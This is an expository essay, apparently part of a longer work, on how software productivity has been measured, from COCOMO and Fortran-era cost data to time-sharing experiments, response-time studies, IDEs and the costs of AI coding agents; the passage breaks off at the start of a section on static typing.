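
An effort model predicts how much labour a project will need from its size. The best known is COCOMO, short for Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm developed from experience with cost estimates for large government projects at the defence contractor TRW. Its later version, COCOMO II, has this form:

effort = A × size^E × multipliers

Effort is measured in person-months and size usually in thousands of lines of code. Modellers fit the constant A to past projects, and one edition of the *COCOMO Reference Manual* sets it at 2.45. The exponent E is usually a little above 1 because large projects need disproportionately more work. The multipliers adjust for factors such as staff ability and product complexity.

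In the *COCOMO Quick Reference*, the effort multiplier for software tools runs from 1.17 for very poor ones to 0.78 for very good ones, a speedup of 1.5. Experience with the language and tools gives a speedup of up to 1.43. The programming language affects the estimate mostly through the size of the program. The guide converts each function point to 320 lines of assembly or 128 lines of C, the same ratios as in Jones's table. Switching a planned project from assembly to C therefore cuts its estimated size, and roughly its estimated total effort, by a factor of 2.5. But if coding is 30% of the work, as Jones assumes, and the switch reduces only that part, the speedup is only 1.22.

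*Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, which introduced COCOMO 2.0, listed evaluating the effects of better technology among the model's aims. COCOMO can do this for planning, but it can't measure how much a new tool has saved, because its answer only reflects the multiplier that the modellers put in.

Models that predict programming effort can be far off. Connolley reports that when Chris Kemerer tried four of them on 15 projects in 1987, the average error was about 600% for COCOMO and 103% for Albrecht's function points. A model called SLIM had the largest error, 772%, but after rescaling, its predictions explained 88% of the variation in effort, compared with 55% for function points. Much of the error was therefore in the scale, which a firm can correct by fitting the model to its own past projects.

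### Timed tasks

The most direct way to measure a tool's speedup is to time people doing the same job with and without it. Kennedy, Koelbel and Schreiber, in *Defining and Measuring the Productivity of Programming Languages*, proposed measuring the total time to solve a problem, which is the time to write the program plus the time to run it as often as needed. Suppose a program takes 100 hours to write in an old language and 25 hours to run over its lifetime. A new language that halves the writing time but doubles the running time reduces the total from 125 hours to 100, a speedup of 1.25. If people run the program twice as often, the total is 150 hours in either language. Timing only the programmers can therefore give the wrong answer for heavy scientific computing.

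Kennedy and colleagues saw that timed comparisons were practical only for small programs. Few organisations will pay two teams to build the same large system, and a single team that builds it twice will have learned from the first attempt. Programmers also differ so much that a fair test needs many of them. For *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl*, Prechelt (2000) collected 80 versions, by 74 programmers, of a program that turned telephone numbers into words. The C, C++ and Java programmers were students in a controlled experiment. They received 50 marks for taking part and lost 10 each time their program failed an acceptance test, which gave them a reason not to submit rushed, incorrect work.

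The other programmers were volunteers who timed themselves. Some had thought about the problem for days before starting the clock, and one reported taking breaks. Prechelt checked their hours against the rule of thumb that programmers write the same number of lines an hour in any language. The hours were plausible on average, but the check is valid only if the rule is true.

Prechelt also supplied the requirements. About a third of the programmers misread one of them at first, but nobody had to discover what the client wanted or fit the program into an existing system. Much of the essential work was done before the timing began, so a speedup on such a task probably overstates the gain on a real project. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI* came closer to ordinary work. It used real issues from projects the developers already knew and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each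 one, so no developer had to do the same task twice.

### Delivery metrics and surveys

Many firms now track how quickly and safely finished code reaches users. The best-known measures come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google. Its original four are how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to get from the shared code repository to users, what share of releases cause a failure, and how long the team takes to recover from one. Measuring both speed and reliability makes it harder for a team to look good by rushing. A team can still improve its scores artificially by splitting one change into five releases or by not counting an outage as a failure.

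DORA measures lead time from when a programmer commits a change, after most of the thinking and typing is done. The remaining work is largely building, testing, approval and release. A large improvement in these steps removes accidental difficulty, but the time saved may be a small part of the time the whole job takes.

Researchers from GitHub, Microsoft and the University of Victoria published a broader framework, SPACE, in 2021. The letters stand for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. They advised firms to choose measures from at least three of these areas, including at least one based on developers' own views. A manager who counted only activity might not notice that the most helpful person on a team spends the day answering other people's questions. But SPACE has no single unit of output, so it can't show that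 a tool made anyone twice as productive.

Surveys are easy to run and can reveal delays that logs don't record, such as waiting for a colleague's decision. But they measure speedup poorly, because developers can feel faster with a tool that is slowing them down.

### When AI writes the code

An AI coding agent can produce thousands of lines in minutes, so lines per programmer now depend heavily on how much of the writing people hand over to agents. Someone may also have to review those lines, so they can add work as well as output. Function points measure output better because they count what the user receives, whoever wrote it.

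The input has become harder to measure as well. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, argues that the older effort models treat cost as human labour and have no term for the cost of running agents. ACEM adds up the costs of the AI model, the people who supervise and correct it, and the computing infrastructure around it. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. El-Ramly cites evidence that an agent can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a task as on another, and that using more tokens does not reliably lead to success.

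How much this matters depends on how people use the agents. El-Ramly reports Anthropic's figure of about $13 per developer per active day for typical use of its Claude Code agent, which is small compared with a salary. Agents that work largely on their own can cost as much as the human labour or more. ACEM is still a proposal, with no values for its constants and no test on real projects.

The speedup in human hours can also differ from the speedup in elapsed time. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes describing a task, an agent works on it for three hours, and the developer spends 40 minutes checking the result. If the developer would have needed three hours alone, the speedup is 3 in human hours but 0.75 in elapsed time. El-Ramly notes that studies of AI coding assistants have mostly measured the human effort saved, not the cost of the tools or of maintaining the code later.

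### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends partly on the size of the effect. A tenfold gain would be hard to miss even if two function point counts differed by 50%. For a tool that might save 20% of the time, counting errors and differences between projects are large enough to hide the saving, so timed tasks with random assignment are the best option.

The right measure depends on what someone wants to know. A firm that has changed languages over ten years can use function points to check whether it delivers more business software per person, provided that people count them directly rather than converting them from lines of code. Lines of code are adequate for comparing similar projects in one language. COCOMO helps a firm decide how many people its next project needs, once the firm has fitted it to its own records. DORA's measures show whether finished work is waiting too long for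 release, and a survey can help to find out why. With AI agents, it makes sense to record human hours, elapsed time and money spent separately, because a firm short of programmers and a firm facing a deadline want to save different things.

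## From assembly to high-level languages

High-level languages are usually estimated to have made programmers at least five times as productive. That estimate rests on a few measurements from the 1950s and 1960s.

### What a compiler takes over

Suppose a firm wants to know its total wage bill for 1,000 employees. In Fortran, which IBM released for its 704 computer in 1957, a programmer could write:

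```
  DIMENSION HOURS(1000), RATE(1000)
  TOTAL = 0.0
  DO 5 I = 1, 1000
5 TOTAL = TOTAL + HOURS(I) * RATE(I)
```

The DIMENSION line reserves room for two lists of 1,000 numbers. The DO line repeats the statement labelled 5 with I equal to 1, then 2, and so on up to 1,000. In assembly the programmer spells out every step, roughly like this:

```
      put 0 in TOTAL
      put 1 in index register A
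LOOP  load the number at HOURS, position A
      multiply it by the number at RATE, position A
      add TOTAL
      store the result in TOTAL
      add 1 to register A
      if A is not above 1000, jump to LOOP
```

The assembly programmer also has to reserve the memory, pick a register to hold the position in the lists, and make the jump go to the correct instruction. If another part of the program needs that register, the programmer has to save its contents and restore them afterwards.

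Tables cause more trouble because memory is one long row of locations. A program that stores hours by employee and by week has to use multiplication to calculate where each figure is. Assembly programmers avoided the multiplication by adding a fixed amount to the previous address whenever the program moved through the table in regular steps. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), John Backus, who led the Fortran team at IBM, described how the compiler detected places where the same shortcut was safe. The 704 had only three index registers, so the compiler first produced a program for an imaginary machine with unlimited index registers, estimated how often each part would run, and then rewrote the program to use only three.

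Backus (1976) remembered programming in the early 1950s as fun, largely because of the absurd difficulties the machines created. Programmers doubted that a compiler could handle those difficulties as well as they did, and earlier systems that made programming easier had slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. The Fortran team feared that programmers would reject a compiler if the programs it produced ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, so the team treated efficiency as the main difficulty and considered the language simple to design.

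### What Fortran saved

IBM's customers had a financial reason to want a compiler. According to Backus, the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If programmers took half the budget and debugging took half the computer's time, programming and debugging together made up three-quarters of the total cost.

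In its preliminary report of 1954, the Fortran team predicted that the language would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and more than halve the cost of solving a problem. Backus later called the team hopelessly optimistic about debugging. By the time the compiler was ready, the stated goal was to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what they had been. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) gave the example of a programmer who took a one-day course, wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours, and found and fixed one mistake. The compiler turned these statements into about 1,000 machine instructions. The programmer guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. On that guess, Fortran made the coding about six times faster. The team admitted that one case chosen by the makers of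 a system is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.

A year later, Backus (1958) reported better data in *Automatic Programming*. Most computer centres kept no accurate records of programming costs, but the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract, did, and it had analysed many jobs in each language. A debugged instruction compiled from Fortran cost about a quarter as much as one written in assembly. Compiled Fortran programs were about as long and as fast as assembly programs for the same job, so the programming cost of a job also fell to about a quarter.

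The saving on the whole job was smaller, because programming and debugging in assembly usually made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem. Cutting that part to a quarter reduces the total cost by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, so the 1954 forecast that the cost would more than halve was right only for jobs where programming and debugging were a large share of the cost. The figures also compare different jobs, and the firm may have used Fortran mainly for jobs that suited it.

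Customers evidently thought the saving was real. In April 1958 more than half of 26 computer centres that answered a survey were using Fortran for most of their problems. George Ryckman recalled in *Transcript of Question and Answer Session* that Fortran grew to account for virtually all computing at General Motors' research laboratories.

Haverty and Patrick (1963), in *Programming Languages and Standardization in Command and Control*, were less impressed. Writing for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, they searched the literature and found hardly any controlled experiments. They said there were no statistics, but guessed that a successful compiler tripled or quadrupled the number of instructions per working hour and doubled the machine time. They thought the compilers of the day helped little with debugging. Compiling took so long that programmers corrected the machine code directly,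 and then had to keep two versions of the program consistent.

Haverty and Patrick also anticipated part of Brooks's argument. They wrote that coding took roughly 30% of the elapsed time in large military systems, and that formulating the problem and testing held projects up. They expected high-level languages to have no material effect on the time or cost of formulating the problem. If coding takes 30% of the time, eliminating it would speed up a project by a factor of 1.43.

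### Where the factor of five comes from

The factor of five goes back to Multics, a time-sharing operating system that MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric built in the 1960s. They wrote nearly all of it in PL/I, a high-level language, when most teams wrote operating systems in assembly. F. J. Corbató of MIT, one of the designers, reported in *PL/I As a Tool for System Programming* (1969) that programmers produced about the same number of debugged lines a day in either kind of language, though he gave no figures. If that is true, and one line of PL/I does the work of several lines of assembly, productivity rises by the same multiple.

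Brooks gave figures for the idea in *Calling the Shot*, a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month*. The assembly figures came from IBM's System/360 operating system and a telephone switching system at Bell Laboratories. Teams writing control programs, which manage the machine, produced 600 to 800 debugged instructions per person-year. Teams writing compilers and other language translators produced 2,000 to 3,000. For Multics, Brooks cited Corbató's figure of 1,200 lines of PL/I per person-year and estimated that each line corresponded to three to five words of handwritten machine code.

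Multiplying the Multics figures gives 3,600 to 6,000 words per person-year. The full range of assembly results is 600 to 3,000, so the gain could be anywhere from 1.2 to 10 times. Brooks reached a narrower range by treating 1,200 as a fair average of the control-program and translator figures. On that view, people write the same number of statements a year in both languages, so the gain equals the number of words per line, three to five. He concluded that a suitable language might raise productivity by "as much as five times". *No Silver Bullet* reports that most observers accepted a gain of at least five times, the top of his earlier range.

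The figure of 1,200 lines per person-year doesn't appear in Corbató's article, but it follows from the totals given there. The staff grew steadily from zero to about 50 people over five years, or 125 person-years, and was to produce about 3,000 pages of source code. At 50 lines a page, that is 150,000 lines, or 1,200 per person-year.

The gain can also be calculated from the totals, without assuming how many lines fit on a page. Corbató expected Multics to fill about half a million words of memory, or 4,000 words per person-year. That figure excludes the language translators, so the fair comparison is with control programs written in assembly, at 600 to 800 words per person-year. This gives a gain of between 5 and 6.7. However, he judged the compiled code to be about half as good as handwritten code. If it was also twice as long, a handwritten version would have needed only 250,000 words,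 and the gain drops to between 2.5 and 3.3. All of these totals were projections, because Multics wasn't finished.

Even with a clean calculation, the comparison would be weak, because it covers only a handful of projects, with different teams and different kinds of program. Brooks's own rule of thumb was that compilers are three times as hard to write as ordinary batch programs, and operating systems three times as hard as compilers. A ninefold difference in difficulty could easily hide a fivefold effect of language, or be mistaken for one. The Multics programmers also used CTSS, an earlier time-sharing system, which may account for some of their output.

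Results from small jobs aren't conclusive either, because programmers don't keep up the same pace on large projects. At the pace of the 47-statement Fortran job, a programmer would write more than 20,000 statements in a year of 2,000 hours, nearly twenty times the Multics rate. Brooks compared this kind of extrapolation to using sprint times to prove that a runner can cover a mile in under three minutes.

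### Fitting the factor into a whole project

A fivefold productivity gain on a whole project is possible only if at least 80% of the work is accidental. In Brooks's own breakdown of a project, coding and testing together make up less than that. Eliminating coding, which is about a sixth of the work, would make the project only 1.2 times as fast, and eliminating all the testing as well would make it 3 times as fast.

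The figures are easier to reconcile if the factor of five applies to writing code and not to the whole project. Feign (1975), in *A limitation of higher-order languages*, gives both kinds of figure. Feign wrote that programmers could produce two to five times as much code for the same effort in a high-level language. But the Air Force's experience, which Feign took from an earlier report, showed a much smaller saving on the total cost of development:

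| Phase | Relative cost in assembly | Relative cost in a high-level language |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 100 | 100 |
| Coding | 50 | 25 |
| Debugging | 80 | 60 |
| Validation | 100 | 75 |
| Total | 330 | 260 |

The total falls by about a fifth, which is a productivity gain by a factor of 1.27. Coding is 15% of the assembly total, close to Brooks's sixth, but the overall gain is larger than eliminating coding would have given. Of the 70 units saved, 45 come from debugging and validation. Programmers evidently do some of the work of dealing with the machine after coding, when they look for a wrong address or a misplaced jump, so the accidental share is larger than the share of coding. Feign added that newer projects had sometimes saved as much as 50%, which would be a gain by a factor of 2.

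The accidental share also depends on the kind of program. A scientist in 1957 often already had the equations, and Backus and colleagues noted that in many cases making the general plan for solving a problem was a small task compared with working out and coding the machine procedures. An accidental share near 0.8 is believable for such work, but much less so for an operating system or a telephone exchange, where people have to decide what the program should do in thousands of situations.

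None of this explains the fivefold gain in the Multics comparison. Brooks thought the Multics figures covered the same kinds of effort as the assembly figures, which included planning and testing as well as coding. PL/I would therefore have had to save most of the time spent on planning and testing too. More likely, the projects differed in other ways, or the gain was nearer to threefold. The rest of the evidence fits a gain of about fourfold in writing and debugging code, and between 1.3-fold and 2.3-fold on the whole job.

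### Whether a line costs the same in every language

Brooks thought it reasonable that programmers should write the same number of lines per year whatever the language, because each statement takes a certain amount of thought and gives them a certain number of chances to make a mistake. Feign called this a generally used rule of thumb. Barry Boehm came close to assuming it in his COCOMO model.

The Fortran records suggest a different answer. One Fortran statement produced seven machine instructions on average, and each instruction cost a quarter as much as one written in assembly. A Fortran statement therefore cost 1.75 times as much as a line of assembly, almost the same ratio as in Sommerville's example of C. If every line had cost the same, the saving would have been sevenfold instead of fourfold. The smaller saving is consistent with denser lines taking more thought.

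Harrison and Adrangi (1986), in *The Role of Programming Language in Estimating Software Development Costs*, analysed a much larger sample, 279 US Department of Defense projects written in assembly, COBOL, Fortran or PL/I. They found that any of the three high-level languages reduced the effort needed for a project of a given size. What this implies for the constant-lines rule depends on what "size" means. If it means lines of source code, a high-level line took less effort than a line of assembly, the opposite of what the Fortran records imply. If it means machine instructions, the finding agrees with the other studies.

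Either way, the study supports the direction of Brooks's conclusion but not the factor of five. It also doesn't show how much of the difference the languages caused. Project managers presumably chose assembly where the limits on speed and memory were tightest, and a program that barely fits its computer takes a lot of work to write in any language.

### When assembly stayed cheaper

Saving programmers' time was not always worth the price in hardware. Feign had helped to choose a computer for a military aircraft system at Rockwell International. The software would cost about $1.5 million in assembly and a little under $1.2 million in a high-level language. But the compiled program needed a faster computer with more memory, at about $37,000 instead of $32,000. The number of computers at which the two choices cost the same is the saving on software divided by the extra cost of each computer:

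break-even number = $300,000 / $5,000 = 60

The customer wanted 200 to 400 of them, so the high-level language would have added $1 million to $2 million in hardware to save $300,000 in programming.

Better compilers reduced the extra memory and running time that high-level languages needed compared with assembly. In some earlier aerospace programs, they had needed 60% more memory and 70% more running time. HAL/S was designed for aerospace work, and its developers reported increases of only 12% and 10%. But the programmers in that comparison had put in as much effort as they would have in assembly, because they used the time they saved to make the program efficient.

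Cheaper hardware also favored high-level languages. Feign expected memory prices to fall by about 35% a year and the price of the rest of the computer by 20%. In Feign's tables, using a high-level language adds $6,600 to the cost of each control computer with 16,000 words of memory in 1975, and $1,000 in 1980. With a saving of about $92,500 on the software, the high-level language is cheaper for up to 14 machines in 1975 and about 90 in 1980. Assembly would still have been cheaper for car controls or pocket calculators, which manufacturers make by the thousand or the million.

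### What Multics paid and gained

The Multics team planned to install only a few machines, and it accepted slower code in exchange for a system that people could understand and change. PL/I programs ran about half as well as handwritten code, and a good programmer's first attempt was often five to ten times worse. Corbató thought this was mainly because programmers didn't realise how much work a simple statement could require. One of them declared a list of 37-bit items on a machine with 36-bit words, and the compiler laid them out across the word boundaries. The team's best remedy so far was to have the compiler print "IDIOTIC" beside such code.

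Most of this inefficiency did little harm, because the computer spent most of its time on users' programs and rarely ran large parts of the operating system. But Corbató warned that a factor of five or ten in the wrong place could make the system fail.

The compiler also took a lot of work to build. Two Bell Laboratories researchers, Doug McIlroy and Robert Morris, expected to have a temporary one working in six months. With a few helpers, they took more than 15 months to make it barely usable, and people spent another 18 months improving it. An outside supplier had promised a polished replacement, but the team gave up on it after about two years. Comparisons of hours per program leave out this work, which is small for each project when many share a compiler but large when a project has to build its own.

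In return, programmers who had learned the language made few mistakes. Many of these were clerical, such as passing values to another part of the program in the wrong order, which the compiler didn't check. New staff could read the code more easily, which mattered because Corbató expected a tenth to a fifth of the people on the project to leave each year.

Corbató most valued the freedom to redesign. One programmer, working part-time, rewrote the program that managed the high-speed drum, a storage device, after somebody saw a way to avoid much of the bookkeeping. The rewrite took less than a month and cut the program from 50,000 words to 10,000, though it still needed some testing. Two other programmers spent just under two months on a program that controlled input and output. By dropping about a tenth of its features and simplifying its connections to other parts, they cut it from 65,000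 words to 30,000 and made it five to ten times as fast in critical places, which more than made up for the compiler's inefficiency there.

Measured in lines or words, both rewrites count as negative output. They also suggest that PL/I helped with essential work. It made rewriting easy enough that the team could act on its insight about the bookkeeping and produce a second design, though the insight didn't come from the language. Corbató thought almost any compiler might have had the same effect. Nobody rewrote the same programs in assembly for comparison, and the first versions may have been so large partly because PL/I made it easy to write wasteful code.

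Corbató wasn't sure he would choose PL/I again. He would probably use Fortran to meet a firm deadline, but for a problem with a future he would use PL/I or something equivalent.

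## Interactive computing and development environments

Even with a good compiler, programmers using batch processing often waited hours to find out whether a program worked. Time-sharing cut the wait to seconds for small jobs, because the computer ran each user's program in turn for a fraction of a second and skipped users who had nothing to run. Development environments later combined the editor, compiler and debugger, which removed some of the steps between changing a line and seeing the effect.

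### Waiting and losing the thread

When results come back slowly, programmers lose time waiting for them and then remembering what the run was for. Suppose someone fixing the payroll program has six corrections to make and must test each before starting the next. With a two-hour turnaround (the time from handing in a job to getting the output back), they wait 12 hours in total. If they need ten minutes each time to remember what they were doing, that adds another hour. At a terminal that answers in ten seconds, they wait one minute in total and forget little. Programmers can do other work during a two-hour wait, but that probably makes it harder to remember where they were.

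Brooks suspected that the worst effect of slow computer responses was that programmers' grasp of a complex system as a whole faded while they waited. He expected no further benefit from shortening the delay below about 100 milliseconds.

### Testing time-sharing against batch

In the mid-1960s, managers of computer centres disagreed about whether time-sharing was worth the cost. It needed more hardware and software than batch processing on the same computer, and some critics expected it to make programmers lazy and careless. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966) described two experiments on the question at the System Development Corporation in California. As far as they knew, nobody had timed programmers on standard tasks under controlled conditions before. The paper reached a wide readership in 1968.

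In the first experiment, 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs. The Algebra program had to solve equations that a user typed in and catch certain typing errors. The Maze program had to find the only path through a 20-by-20-cell maze. Six programmers debugged Algebra online and Maze offline, and the other six did the reverse. Online, they used the company's time-sharing system in the normal way. Offline, they gave the experimenters written instructions for each run and got the results two hours later, which was faster than at most batch centres. Everyone wrote the code offline. Debugging time began once a program compiled without serious errors and ended when it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly.

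The second experiment used nine trainees and two easier problems, a sorting routine and a puzzle with four marked cubes. All the trainees worked at terminals, but in the "offline" condition they had to leave the system after every run and might have to wait some minutes for a free terminal.

| Task | Debugging hours online | Debugging hours offline | Speedup | Computer seconds online | Computer seconds offline |
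|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (experienced) | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1.46 | 1,266 | 907 |
| Maze (experienced) | 4.0 | 12.3 | 3.08 | 229 | 191 |
| Sorting (trainees) | 0.71 | 4.7 | 6.62 | 11 | 109 |
| Cubes (trainees) | 9.2 | 13.6 | 1.48 | 290 | 875 |

Online debugging was faster on all four tasks. The two speedups for the experienced programmers differ greatly, but each compares one group of six with the other, so if one group was better, that would raise one speedup and lower the other. Taking the geometric mean of the two cancels such a difference and gives a speedup of about 2.1.

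This figure is shaky because a plain comparison of the hours showed no statistically significant difference. The difference became significant only after the researchers reduced the weight of extreme values and adjusted for how fast each person coded. One programmer took 170 hours to debug Algebra offline. Without that person, the offline average falls to about 26 hours, which is less than the online average. Dropping the slowest person from only the offline group isn't a fair comparison, but it shows how much the figure depended on one programmer.

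The debugging hours also included the turnaround time. The online programmers saved 15.7 hours on Algebra and 8.3 on Maze, or about eight and four turnarounds. Waiting could therefore explain the whole gain, and people in a real batch centre would have spent some of that time on other jobs. The trainees' results are better evidence that programmers lose time when they lose track of a problem, because the trainees saved considerably more time than they would have spent waiting for a terminal. Sackman and colleagues suggested that a programmer with constant access doesn't have to warm up to the problem again. But with only nine trainees, the difference in hours could easily have been due to chance.

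The experienced programmers used 40% more computer time online for Algebra and 20% more for Maze, perhaps because they tried things out instead of thinking them through. The trainees used much less. Neither increase was statistically significant at the usual level. Even if the increases were real, the extra computer time was cheap. Butler Lampson, in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, priced comparable computer time at $350 an hour and a programmer's time at no less than $10 an hour. At those prices, debugging Algebra online used an extra $35 of computer time and saved $157 of the programmer's time.

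Lampson objected that the experiment's online system was slow and awkward. Any change to the source code meant recompiling the whole program, so correcting one line took about ten minutes, compared with about ten seconds in the integrated systems that other groups were building. The experiment may therefore have understated what good time-sharing could do.

The experiment also measured only debugging. Brooks's rule of thumb gives half of a project to testing. If all the testing went 2.1 times as fast, the whole project would go 1.35 times as fast. The Defense Science Board's estimate of a two- to fivefold gain from time-sharing could be right only if time-sharing also sped up design or coding. The experiment couldn't test that because everyone coded offline.

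### The 28-to-1 programmer

The experiment became famous for the differences it found between programmers. The slowest took 170 hours to debug Algebra and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Sackman and colleagues wrote that one poor performer could cost as much as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, and that firms could save a great deal by weeding such people out. Other authors repeated the ratio for decades as a measure of how much programmers differ in ability.

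In *Programmer Variability*, Dickey (1981) reexamined the original data and found that the slowest programmer had worked offline in machine language, and the fastest online in a high-level language. The ratio between their times therefore reflected language, turnaround and prior experience as well as ability. Dickey attributed a ratio of only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. Dickey also found that, among the eight who already knew the high-level language, debugging was 2.53 times as fast online as offline, mainly because of the two-hour offline turnaround.

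In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, Prechelt (1999) made a similar correction but was left with a larger ratio. Comparing only people who worked under the same condition reduces the ratio to 14 to 1, and leaving out the three who didn't use the high-level language reduces it to 9.5 to 1. Prechelt also objected to comparing the slowest person with the fastest at all, because the ratio tends to grow with the size of the group, as a larger group is more likely to include someone very slow.

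Prechelt therefore collected working times for 61 tasks from many experiments, with 614 participants, and compared a typical member of the slower half with a typical member of the faster half. The ratio was usually around 2 to 1, and somewhat higher for writing programs. Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister found a ratio of 1.9 in a field study of 166 professionals. Most of Prechelt's participants were students with similar training, so the differences may be larger in a workplace where people have learned to program in different ways. Some of the faster participants also finished early because they did worse work.

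Even a 2 to 1 ratio between programmers is large compared with the effect of most tools. After Prechelt allowed for chance, only half of the experiments showed a difference of more than 14% between conditions. If five people try a new tool and five others use the old one, the result may mostly reflect which group had the faster programmers.

### From hours to seconds

Once time-sharing was common, computer centres had to decide whether to pay for faster responses. Robert B. Miller, an IBM psychologist, had argued that people should wait no longer than two seconds, and designers assumed users spent the wait thinking about their next step. Doherty and Thadhani of IBM disputed this in a company brochure in the early 1980s. They thought people keep a short sequence of commands in mind and that a pause disrupts it.

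Their main evidence was the number of commands programmers gave per hour. When the computer took three seconds to respond, a programmer gave about 180, or one every 20 seconds. When it took 0.3 seconds, a programmer gave 371, or one every 9.7 seconds. The faster computer accounts for only 2.7 of the 10.3 seconds saved per command. The rest came from the programmer, who took 9.4 seconds to give the next command instead of 17.

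Doherty and Thadhani reported a similar pattern at the US National Institutes of Health, where response times had slowed to four seconds under heavy use. The average session grew from 32 minutes to 48, though people still gave about 90 commands in each. If responses had previously taken half a second, the longer waits would account for only about five of the 16 extra minutes.

The brochure was also a sales document, since IBM sold the larger computers that would fix the problem. Shneiderman's 1984 review, *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers*, pointed out that the studies of programmers mostly counted commands per hour, not finished work. Commands that take the computer longer may also give the user more to read and think about, so users could work more slowly after a slow response without the delay being the cause.

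People also change how they work when the computer responds slowly. In one experiment that Shneiderman describes, four experienced users solved complex computational problems with average delays of 1, 4, 16 or 64 seconds. They took about the same time in every condition, because with long delays they thought more carefully and gave fewer commands. In another, novices and experienced programmers debugged a 25-line program equally fast with delays of 0, 5 and 10 seconds.

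IBM's programming centre in Portsmouth, England, measured finished work. It gave one team a terminal for each person and faster connections that cut the response time from 2.3 seconds to 0.84. The team delivered 14.4 function points per person-month, 1.58 times the 9.1 delivered on a similar project six months earlier. Testers also filed fewer than half as many trouble reports per function point.

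That is a large gain for saving a second and a half per command. According to Shneiderman, the centre's other programmers gave 161 commands an hour and waited about 2.2 seconds for each. Waiting took up a tenth of their time at the terminal, so eliminating it would give a speedup of only 1.11. Some of the remaining gain may have come from spending less time recovering a train of thought after each wait. Access to terminals may also have helped, since the other programmers had to share each one among 1.8 people. The team's knowledge that management was trying something new with them may have contributed too.

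The delay below which faster responses stop helping seems to depend on the task. Typists slowed down and made more mistakes when each character appeared 0.1 to 0.5 seconds late, which fits Brooks's limit of a tenth of a second. But people adjusting a graph on a screen did as well with a delay of 0.72 seconds as with 0.16, and took about 50% longer with 1.49. At one IBM laboratory, engineers laying out the wiring of a circuit card took 82 minutes when the response time was 0.6 seconds and 66 minutes when it was 0.25, a speedup of 1.24. A tenth of a second is probably the right limit for typing and drawing, and stricter than necessary for a command that takes half a minute to think of.

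Faster responses can also encourage haste. Shneiderman reports that clerks who assigned telephone circuits made errors in 17% of transactions when the computer answered in 4 seconds, 7% at 12 seconds and 46% at 24 seconds. They still completed the most correct transactions at 4 seconds, because they processed more transactions overall.

### What a development environment adds

ACM Queue's *The Big Bang Theory of IDEs* dates what was arguably the first integrated development environment (IDE), for Dartmouth Basic, to 1964. Brooks believed that Unix and Interlisp had improved productivity "by integral factors", meaning at least twofold, but gave no measurements. He expected only marginal gains after that, the largest from databases that would keep track of the many details a programmer has to remember. Modern IDEs do part of this job with an index of the program, which they use for completion,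 navigation and refactoring.

Researchers would have to time similar tasks with and without one of these features to find out how much time it saves. Usage counts don't measure this, because a developer who renames things ten times a day with a single command might have done so only twice a day by hand. Satisfaction is also a weak guide. The time-use studies put a rough ceiling on how much time better versions of each feature could still save, but they don't measure how much the existing versions have already saved, because most of the developers studied were using modern tools.

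Code completion lists names that would fit at the cursor, so programmers type less and look up less. Brooks thought smart editors could at most prevent syntax errors and simple semantic errors. Coding took 11% of the week in the Microsoft survey by Kumar and colleagues, and completion saves only part of that time unless an AI system proposes whole blocks of code. Completion also works better when the environment has access to the type of each value, so an experiment comparing Java with Groovy in an IDE changes the quality of completion as well as the type system.

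Navigation has more room for improvement. An IDE can jump from a call to the code it runs, or list every place that uses the overtime rate. Halving the 24% of working time that Xia and colleagues recorded for navigation would give a speedup of 1.14, and eliminating it would give 1.32. Developers presumably learn how a program fits together through some of this navigation, and without it they would have to learn that another way.

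A debugger lets the programmer pause a program and inspect its values, instead of adding print statements and running it again. It can show that an employee's overtime is negative, but the programmer still has to work out why. In recent surveys, debugging took 9% to 14% of a programmer's week, so even a debugger that eliminated this work would give a speedup of 1.10 to 1.16.

Automatic refactoring is harder to assess from timesheets because they rarely record it separately. Renaming a function called in 40 other places is clerical work that the tool does in seconds. The larger benefit may be that programmers improve a design they would otherwise have left alone, as the Multics team did when PL/I made rewriting easy. Such improvements might even add hours to the current job, and their benefit would show up in later work on the program.

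Environments also create work. According to the ACM Queue article, vendors bundled so many tools that developers ran several environments at once, each with its own mediocre editor for the same kind of file. The article also criticized "wizards", which generate code from a few menu choices, because developers could spend days looking for a fault in their own code without suspecting the generated part. This is one practitioner's opinion, with no timings, but it describes the kind of added work that the simple speedup formula leaves out.

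Build time is the closest modern counterpart to the old problem of turnaround time. A build turns source code into a program that can run, and often tests it as well. If a developer runs 20 builds in an eight-hour day and waits five minutes for each, cutting the wait to one minute saves 80 minutes, a speedup of 1.2. The gain is smaller if the developer does something useful during builds, and larger if each wait interrupts their concentration.

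Many builds take minutes, and the early experiments provide little evidence about waits of that length. Programmers were slower with a two-hour turnaround, and a ten-second delay made no difference on a 25-line program. The closest case is the nine trainees, who lost more time than they spent waiting. If builds have the same effect, a log of build times will understate the time lost to slow builds.

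## Experiments on static typing and language choice

A type checker can find some mistakes before a program runs. Every value in a program has a type, such as number, text or employee record. In a statically typed language such as Java, programmers usually declare the type of each variable, and the compiler checks that the code uses the variable only in ways its type allows. A dynamically typed language such as Python checks the types in an operation only when the running program reaches it.

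Suppose the payroll program reads an hourly rate from a form, and the programmer forgets to convert it from text to a number. In Java, the code might be:

```
double weeklyPay(double hours, double rate) {
    return hours * rate;
}
weeklyPay(38, "15.50");
```

The compiler rejects the last line, because the quotation marks make "15.50" text. Python accepts the equivalent code:

```
def weekly_pay(hours, rate):
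    return hours * rate

weekly_pay(38, "15.50")
```

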